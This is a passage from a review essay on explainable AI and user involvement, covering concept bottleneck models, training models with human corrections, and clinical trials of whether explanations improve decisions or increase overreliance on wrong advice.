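| The same, with concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Neither of the groups that saw the AI's concepts did significantly better overall than the group that saw only its answer. For emails, however, the concepts did reduce overreliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

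About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is only just significantly better than the answer alone (p = 0.049). But people who use the controls may be more careful, which could explain the higher accuracy. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, but carefulness could matter more when the evidence is visible in a photograph than when someone has to judge whether an email conveys "time pressure".

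Participants also changed only 22% of the wrong concepts in emails and 33% of those in sparrows. A simulated expert fixes every concept it selects, so simulations probably overstate the benefit considerably.

Several recent projects try to make better use of a few corrections. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) convert the second part of the model into small decision trees and use them to identify the concepts most worth correcting. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) introduces a set of synthetic tests and fixes the number of concepts a user may correct in each case. Both are sensible responses to users' lack of time, but a short list of corrections won't help if users ignore it.

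Other projects use language as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the system describes an image in words and a text classifier predicts from the description. The researchers added one concept to each description for the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong, and accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points. But they took the concept from the correct class, so their simulated user already knew the answer. A real user who knew the answer could just enter it. A harder test would involve users who can describe a flower's petals but can't name the species.

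*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also simulates corrections, by raising the value of every concept that the labels mark as present. A mild increase gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and spoiling right ones, so stronger corrections are not always better, even when the information is true.

### Teaching a model what to ignore

The nurse's correction changes only one prediction, so the model may still be wrong about the same patient's heart rate tomorrow. Another approach retrains the model using people's corrections.

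Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recall a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma are actually at greater risk, but in the records they had received better care. A doctor could see that something was wrong, so Ross and colleagues let a person mark inputs that the model should not rely on. The training procedure then minimizes

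Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term penalizes wrong answers, using ŷₙₖ, the predicted probability that case n belongs to class k. In the second term, which is new, Aₙ_d is 1 if the person has marked input d in case n and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. The third term is a standard penalty on large values of the model's parameters θ.

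In the hospital example, a doctor might mark the input that records whether staff ordered a lactate test, because it partly reflects their own suspicions. If the summed log-probabilities change at a rate of 0.3 with respect to this input, the case adds 0.3² × λ₁ = 0.09λ₁ to the total. An unmarked input adds nothing to this term, however sensitive the model is to it. The penalty is gradual because people's marks may be imprecise.

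Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here because the held-out data may contain the same misleading clue as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss function are about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network classified 55% of the test digits correctly without the penalty and about 96% with it, which matched its accuracy on ordinary digits. The researchers had planted the false clue themselves, so no domain expert had to find it.

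Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned this kind of correction into a loop called explanatory interactive learning:

1. The program selects an unlabeled case that should be informative for the model.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If it is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the person marks them.
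4. The program makes copies of the case in which the marked parts are different but the label is the same.
5. It adds the case and the copies to the training data, retrains the model and starts again, until the model is good enough or the budget of questions runs out.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a model that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. A person marks the snow, and retraining the model on altered copies of the image should make it rely less on the snow.

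Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with planted patches. Accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per training image, and to 85% with three. The corrections were simulated, complete and free of mistakes. The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched a model learn but did not correct it. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to match that rule and fell to 12% when they did not, although the predictions were the same each time.

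The students' reactions were reasonable if the explanations were faithful. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats a warning by Teso that the post-hoc explanations in this loop can be fragile and unfaithful. When they are unfaithful, a dermatologist could correct something the model never relied on.

A successful correction can lower a model's measured accuracy. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect disease in sugar beet leaves from images that record many wavelengths of light. The network was 99% accurate, but its explanations showed that it relied on the agar, the jelly under the leaf samples. After corrections, its accuracy fell to 95%.

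The test images contained the same agar, so the uncorrected network could still use it as a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the background with average values from the full images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used average values from the background areas alone, the scores were 81% and 87%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how the shortcut is removed.

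In another test, Schramowski and colleagues taught a network to ignore a source tag that appeared in photographs of horses, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The network could have lost a shortcut or something useful. Comparing it with the original network on photographs without the tag would help show which.

When people do not know what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on most. A domain expert then picks the model whose explanations make the most sense. This takes much less work than marking thousands of cases, but it helps only if one of the models relies on appropriate inputs.

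### Choosing a model by timing people

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, also choose among accurate models, but according to how quickly people can use them. They look for the model M that maximizes

p(M | X) ∝ p(X | M) p(M).

Here p(X | M) is high for models that predict the data X accurately, and p(M) is high for models that people find easy to use. A computer can calculate the first cheaply, but each value of the second requires a user study. The search therefore tries to test as few models as possible:

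1. Train many different models and discard any below an accuracy threshold. In the experiments with people, these were decision trees that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous (at least 95% accurate) or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (at least 80%).
2. Give people one of the trees and several cases, and time how long they take to work out its predictions.
3. Estimate the times for the untested trees from the results for similar ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
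4. Test the tree with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where μ is its estimated time, σ is the uncertainty and κ is usually 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then choose the best tree found.

The formula in step 4 favors models with uncertain time estimates because they might turn out to be much faster. A tree with an estimated time of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2 has a value of 18. A tree estimated at 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 6 has a value of 17, so it goes first.

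The participants were machine learning students and postdocs, seven for the income trees and nine for the mushroom trees. Over ten rounds, their times fell to about the same as for the best trees chosen by simple formal measures. The differences were not statistically significant. People also speed up with practice, but Lage and colleagues checked this on only one person, who got about two seconds faster over ten attempts at the same quiz.

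The search favored small trees with short paths on the mushroom data and trees with few features on the income data. This suggests that no single formal measure of simplicity suits every task, though two small experiments are weak evidence. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer trees. The participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments were not the intended users of either model, and working out a tree's prediction is only a proxy task.

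The researchers first hoped to use online workers. In a pilot, average times for two quite different trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, and individual times varied too much to tell the trees apart. A full search with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000. The researchers concluded that such studies should use the people who will work with the model, because these users are likely to be more patient and more familiar with the task.

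### Doctors' rules for insulin explanations

Of these experiments, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave real specialists the largest role. Its neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The team explained each dose with a method related to SHAP that calculates the contributions of pairs of inputs as well as single inputs.

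Some of the explanations made no medical sense. In one case, staff had cut a patient's pre-lunch insulin dose from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This is a reason to give more insulin, but the explanation listed the combination as lowering the recommended dose.

Three experts reviewed the explanations and judged whether each factor belonged there, whether it pushed the dose in the right direction and whether its size was reasonable. Engineers turned their objections into five groups of rules, which covered changes in blood sugar, other diabetes drugs, missing records, the most relevant blood sugar readings, and combinations of blood sugar and insulin. The explanation method then looked for contributions α that minimized

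(error in reproducing the network's output) + Σₖ λₖ Constraintₖ(α),

where each constraint penalizes explanations that break one of the rules and λₖ sets its strength. The experts and engineers repeated the process until the panel was satisfied.

Three endocrinologists then compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases without knowing which was which. The top ten factors in the original explanations included 58.6% of the factors the endocrinologists themselves considered most important, compared with 80.6% in the final explanations. The share of items with the right factor, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

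But the rules changed only the explanations, not the network. If the network had lowered the dose because of the lunchtime readings, the revised explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. Herman described this danger when he showed how a developer could add a user's expectations to the objective that an explanation minimizes. One rule raised the share of the most relevant blood sugar readings in the explanations from 30.9% to 65.4% in the main group of patients, although the network relied on those readings no more than before. The article by He and colleagues describes the result as better aligned with medical knowledge, which is true, but reports no measure of how closely the revised explanations still matched the network.

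Attribution methods make errors, and the rules might correct some of them, bringing the explanation closer to what the network computes. Only a separate test of faithfulness could show how often that happened.

The team also tested the system with eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with more. Three specialists set a reference dose for each case. The clinicians chose doses under four conditions, always in the same order.

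| What clinicians saw | Cases | Average difference from the reference dose | Average confidence, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 40 | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and AI's dose | 40 | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, AI's dose and revised explanation | 40 | 0.89 units | 8.49 |
| Record, AI's dose and faulty explanation | 10 | Combined score only | Combined score only |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the recommended dose and its explanation than with the record alone, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Adding the explanation to the dose reduced the error by 0.12 units, which was not significant. Clinicians' agreement with the specialists, meaning a change in the same direction and a dose within 20%, rose only from 81.9% to 84.8%.

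He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, because clinicians were significantly more accurate than with the record alone when they saw the AI's dose with an explanation, but not when they saw only the dose. This doesn't follow, since accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI support. The clinicians also saw the same 40 cases in each condition, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, although at least a week passed between rounds.

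The less experienced clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Among senior clinicians, the explanation raised confidence significantly but accuracy only modestly, and extra confidence is useful only if the dose is right.

The team made the faulty explanations by shuffling the factors and their contributions, and had experts check that the results were medically implausible. The clinicians did not know this. With these explanations, the benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors, though the text gives no figures. This is good evidence that clinicians read the explanations and were not just reassured by having them. But the score combined accuracy with confidence, so it could also have fallen because doctors sensibly became less confident when the explanations made no sense.

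These explanations were also worse than a neutral placebo, because the team deliberately made them implausible. The most useful comparison would have been with the explanations before the experts revised them. Without it, the study cannot show that the experts' rules improved anyone's decisions.

### The supply of labels and corrections

Most of the evidence that corrections improve a model comes from experiments in which no expert made them.

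| Study | Source of the knowledge or corrections | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Dataset labels, including one radiologist's earlier readings | Model's accuracy |
| Furby and colleagues | 12 dermatology doctors and trainees; 104 laypeople, 52 with sliders | Accuracy of the model and of the people using it |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 laypeople, of whom 173 could change concepts | Accuracy, confidence and trust |
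| Ross and colleagues | Researchers who had planted the false clues | Model's accuracy |
| Teso and Kersting | Simulated annotator; 17 students answered questions | Model's accuracy; students' beliefs |
| Lage and colleagues | 16 responses per round from machine learning students and postdocs, across two experiments | Time to work out a prediction |
| He and colleagues | Three experts wrote rules; eight clinicians used the result | Agreement with experts, dose accuracy and confidence |

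Labeling is a large part of the work. The knee dataset has ten findings for each of 36,369 data points, or more than 360,000 concept values. Koh and colleagues could use them because radiologists had already recorded them. They also found that a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match a standard network, so needing fewer x-rays can partly offset the work of detailed labeling. A hospital that wanted the concept "unusually fast heart rate for this patient" would probably have to create the labels from scratch.

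Marking false clues can take less work. In a simple test with colored pixels, Ross and colleagues marked 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, and this changed the rule that a network learned, provided that every training batch included some of them. Real clues may be harder to mark, especially when an input such as a single pixel means nothing on its own.

Developers can also use a model that handles both images and text to supply the concepts, as in several methods Bogani and colleagues cite. This saves experts' time but removes them from the step where they would have contributed their knowledge. Somebody still has to check the labels, since Bogani and colleagues consider unreliable labels a major problem for these models.

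Experts may also disagree about the right label. Koh and colleagues settled inconsistent bird labels by majority, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. That is fine for crows, but a vote among clinicians about whether a heart rate is unusual could overrule the one nurse who knows the patient. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which the concepts people identified varied widely and led to worse predictions than the model's own.

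The insulin team discussed their disagreements, which is manageable with three experts. All the doctors in the study worked in China, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' similar habits may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to the altered copies when corrections may be wrong, but this leaves open whose correction should count when two specialists disagree.

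Even an expert who is usually right can do harm by correcting too much. The bird models predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly, so a person who re-entered all of them would have to be more accurate than that to help on average. It makes more sense for users to correct only what they are sure of, particularly facts unavailable to the model, such as a patient's normal heart rate.

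## Controlled experiments with the intended users

Simulated corrections show how much people's knowledge could improve a model, but not whether the model's explanations help people. To test that, researchers have to compare the decisions intended users make with and without the explanations.

### A definition of benefit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the benefit in terms of decisions. They score each decision according to what turns out to be true, such as a biopsy for a patient who does or does not have the disease. The benefit of an explanation, which they call its behavioral value, is

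B − B₀,

where B is the expected score of people who see the AI's prediction with the explanation, and B₀ is the expected score of people who see the same prediction without it.

In an invented example, nurses assess 100 ward patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate. Missing one of these patients does five times as much harm as calling the emergency team needlessly, so a miss counts as five points and a needless call as one. With the risk score alone, the nurses miss six patients and make ten needless calls, for a total of 6 × 5 + 10 = 40 points. With the attribution as well, they miss three patients and make 15 needless calls, for a total of 3 × 5 + 15 = 30 points. The attribution reduces harm by 10 points per 100 patients, even though the share of correct decisions falls from 84% to 82%. Most experiments report some form of accuracy, which ignores such differences in harm.

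Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from the usual kind of explanation. SHAP, for example, calculates its chart from the patient's data and the model, so someone who drew every correct conclusion from the data and the prediction would learn nothing new from the chart. It can help only because people overlook or misjudge information they already have. The proof does not cover displays that add outside facts, such as a colleague's note that the patient is in pain. Users often ask for such facts, which is one reason to expect that consulting users will help more than inventing another attribution method.

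An experiment can also show no benefit because people had little to gain. Guo and colleagues suggest first estimating how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the case data, and then how much of the useful information in that data people's decisions already reflect. In an experiment they reanalyzed, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, even explanations written by experts added nothing because they contained little information that people's judgments didn't already reflect.

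There are good reasons to offer explanations besides improving decisions. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader said that radiologists who are responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably avoid a tool they cannot review, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Another imagined a loan officer who approves an application after learning that the AI rejected it because the applicant, being trans, had less job security, although that decision could score worse on the AI's own measure. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which the score leaves out something important. Still, anyone who claims that explanations improve care has to show that B is greater than B₀.

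### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), fourteen dermatologists labeled 3,611 magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles with the features they use in diagnosis, such as "grey patterns". An AI learned to detect these features and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that indicate melanoma. Its explanations named the features and outlined them on the photograph.

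In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The AI was the same in the last two stages, so the difference in results between them estimates the benefit of the explanation, though practice could also have contributed.

| | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
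| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas diagnosed correctly and the share of moles diagnosed correctly. It was 66.2% without AI, so most of the improvement came from the AI's diagnosis. The explanation raised clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

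The last row of the table is concerning because the explanations may have made clinicians considerably more willing to accept wrong diagnoses, although the 95% confidence interval for the increase (−1.2 to 10.9 percentage points) includes zero. Clinicians also trusted the AI slightly more when it named the same features as they had. The correlation was tiny (0.087), but its direction is consistent with Herman's claim that people trust models that match their expectations.

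In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an extended version of the AI with 76 dermatologists and did find a gain. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 photographs, so the gain amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. They saw the same photographs twice, always with the explanation the second time, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the second look. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

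Both results are compatible with a real gain of one or two points. Their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to 3 points for the first experiment and 0.6 to 5 points for the second. A gain of one or two points would be worth having in melanoma diagnosis if it did not come with more overreliance, but it would be much smaller than the six points that the AI's diagnosis added in the first experiment.

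### When the advice is wrong

Explanations could be most useful when they expose bad predictions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

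Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard AI and its explanations than with no AI. This figure includes the effect of the predictions, so it does not isolate the benefit of the explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions, and according to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the study, the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

This is especially discouraging because the explanations revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this should have discounted the prediction. Clinicians may instead have assumed that the AI had noticed something relevant near the highlighted area. Asking a few clinicians what a highlighted bone meant to them might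 have exposed the problem before the trial.

In the insulin study by He and colleagues, faulty explanations did reduce the benefit of the AI's help. Those explanations were lists of named factors, and a medically absurd item may be easier to notice in a list than in a highlighted image. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Some experiments cannot detect overreliance because the AI's advice in them is always correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the study used only cases with correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, including a reassuring but uninformative explanation.

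Tests with wrong advice are rare in medical imaging too. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly measured safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

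In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and the added detail made them less accurate than they were with the simplest version of the AI's advice. The two studies with good results tested designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other gave 16 clinicians similar past cases to compare. These designs are promising, but the samples were small.

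A larger experiment fell outside the review's main sample because people had made its explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

### Trust, preference and accuracy across studies

Ud Din and colleagues also counted how often explanations improved other outcomes, including only studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

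| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the benefit of explanations, because the review accepted comparisons with no AI as well as with AI without explanations. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone and 88.5% when saliency maps were added. The 0.8-point gain from the maps was not significant, and 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong.

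Many of the studies were also small. Of the 51, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Only four studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one of these, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. Another found that diagnoses improved at three medical centers.

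Preference is easier to study than accuracy because researchers can just ask people what they prefer, but it is a poor substitute. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) had 21 eye specialists rate how well heatmaps matched the AI's diagnosis. The specialists rated the team's own method highest. The team acknowledges that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility. The specialists made no diagnoses with the heatmaps, so the highest-rated method might not help anyone diagnose disease.

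Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood explanations better than they did.

An earlier review of ten studies, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found more mixed evidence on trust. It covers research up to March 2023. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. The studies measured different things as trust, including confidence scores and the intention to use the AI. As Rosenbacke and colleagues stress, higher trust is good only if it is warranted.

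*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest synthesis of effects on performance. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with participants including doctors, students and online workers. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

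Guo and colleagues cite this result as coming from "370 studies", but 370 is the number of effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues took from the 106 experiments. The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because many of the results with and without explanations come from different experiments, with different tasks, AIs and participants. Randomly giving explanations to half the people in each experiment would be a much better test.

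An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Newer experiments support this suspicion. Explanations helped laypeople classify radiology reports in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depended on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations, but a nonsignificant average isn't enough to justify that.

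Vaccaro and colleagues' strongest result may be more useful for understanding when explanations are needed. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. They think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to override the AI. Explanations are supposed to help less skilled people make that judgment, but on average there is little sign that they have.

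### Comparing a standard explanation with one shaped by users

None of these results shows whether involving users improves explanations. Testing that would require an experiment that compares an explanation designed with users against a standard one for the same model. Ud Din and colleagues say that direct comparisons of explanation types in the same clinical context are rare, and the ones they discuss do not isolate the effect of user involvement.

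The nearest case is an intensive-care study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). It used an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Experienced intensive-care physicians and other experts commented on the screen as the team designed it, and helped the team rearrange the patient's measurements to match the way clinicians report them.

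Twenty-four clinicians then chose treatments for four patients from past hospital records. They saw a different display for each patient, always in this order:

1. the patient's data without AI
2. the AI's recommendation in words
3. the recommendation with a SHAP chart
4. the recommendation with a chart comparing five possible treatments, including how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients

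The third display is a standard explanation. The fourth came from the design work, when the team noticed that the AI often rated several treatments almost equally.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone. As Sivaraman and colleagues word it, the SHAP chart also beat the comparison of treatments by 0.75 points, though not significantly (p = 0.12). That would put the comparison only 0.08 points ahead of words alone, which fits poorly with their statement that both charts made the AI seem more useful. The 0.75 may instead be the comparison's lead over words alone. On either reading, the comparison, which came from the design work, did not outperform the standard SHAP chart.

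Clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time with every version of the AI, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions per display. Nobody knows which treatment was right for these patients, so agreement with the AI does not measure decision quality, and the experiment provides no estimate of B − B₀. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians usually did.

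Measuring only whether clinicians agreed with the AI also misses much of how they used its advice. Twelve of the 24 clinicians "negotiated" with the AI, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by delaying part of the treatment. Seven ignored it, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of each recommendation.

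The clinicians' comments revealed problems that the design work had missed. The SHAP chart explained why the AI had put a patient in a particular state, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that state. One clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen would be a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. Another compared a recommended dose of 75 milliliters of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The team had taken the model from earlier research, so clinicians had helped to shape the display but not the doses the model could recommend.

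The comparison has serious limits as a test of user involvement. The fixed order mixes the effect of each display with practice and fatigue. The two charts also contain different information, and the idea of comparing treatments seems to have come from the researchers rather than from a clinician's request.

The melanoma experiments could have provided a better test by including another group of dermatologists who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same AI. Chanda and colleagues could then have measured whether explanations in dermatologists' own terms were better than heatmaps. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review that found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, reports that Grad-CAM was the most common image-based method.

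Studies of prostate scans suggest that some types of explanation might help radiologists more than others. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists found attribution maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, and a companion study in which such maps did not help radiologists find tumors. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on medical concepts, and their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy improved. But the studies had different designs and very few participants, so the type of explanation is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

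In the hospital example, a proper test would randomly assign nurses to see the 28% risk alone, with a standard SHAP chart, or with a display that other nurses helped design. Some of the scores would have to be wrong, and the researchers would need to know which patients later deteriorated. The nurses in the trial should not have taken part in the design, because people may favor or better understand a display they helped create.

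Such a trial would have to be large. Based on the spread of results in the first melanoma experiment, a similar design would need about 200 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy, and about 800 for a one-point difference. Replacing one explanation of a prediction with another will probably change accuracy less than adding an explanation where there was none, so the trial may need to be able to detect a one-point difference.

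Even a clear result would apply only to the displays in the trial, because a team can consult nurses and still produce a bad chart, or produce a good one without consulting anyone. To test the requirement to consult users, researchers would have to give several design teams the same model, randomly choose which teams consult nurses, and compare the decisions that nurses make with each team's display. The consultations need not take long, since the nine interviews about adverse events took at most nine hours in total. Recruiting enough nurses to compare the displays would be much harder.

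## Experiments on substitutes for the intended users

Trials with hundreds of nurses are hard to arrange, so researchers usually test explanations with substitutes. They simplify the task, recruit crowd workers or students, calculate a score, or have a language model answer in a person's place. A team can use a substitute to choose between two displays if it ranks them in the same order as nurses' decisions would, even if it doesn't reproduce the nurses' results exactly.

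### Predicting the AI's answer

A common simplified task is to predict the AI's output from its explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this task with the decision it stands in for. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients.

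In the first experiment, 183 online workers knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 workers judged the meals for themselves. Of these workers, 65 saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw only the answer and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
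| Judging meals: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Those who judged meals preferred and trusted the explanation that left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Accuracy on the prediction task was the same with both explanations, so it did not reveal this risk.

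Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort, since people judging a meal can skip the explanation. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them read more carefully. If so, design projects have the same problem when users think aloud, as the Siegen radiologists did while trying their prototypes.

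The team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but the experiments cover only one topic and two kinds of explanation. The study also reports that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02). This gain is less certain than it looks because the p-value calculation assumes that each person's 24 answers are independent, and only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

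### The same fraud analysts, twice

Two studies of online fraud avoided most of these substitutions. Both used the same retailer's real transactions and working fraud model, and the same three professional analysts. The analysts reviewed transactions that were hard for the model to classify, first without the model's fraud score, then with it, and finally with the score and an explanation listing six factors.

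In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that analysts were most accurate when they saw only the transaction. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then changed the design and found no benefit from the same three explanation methods.

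| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
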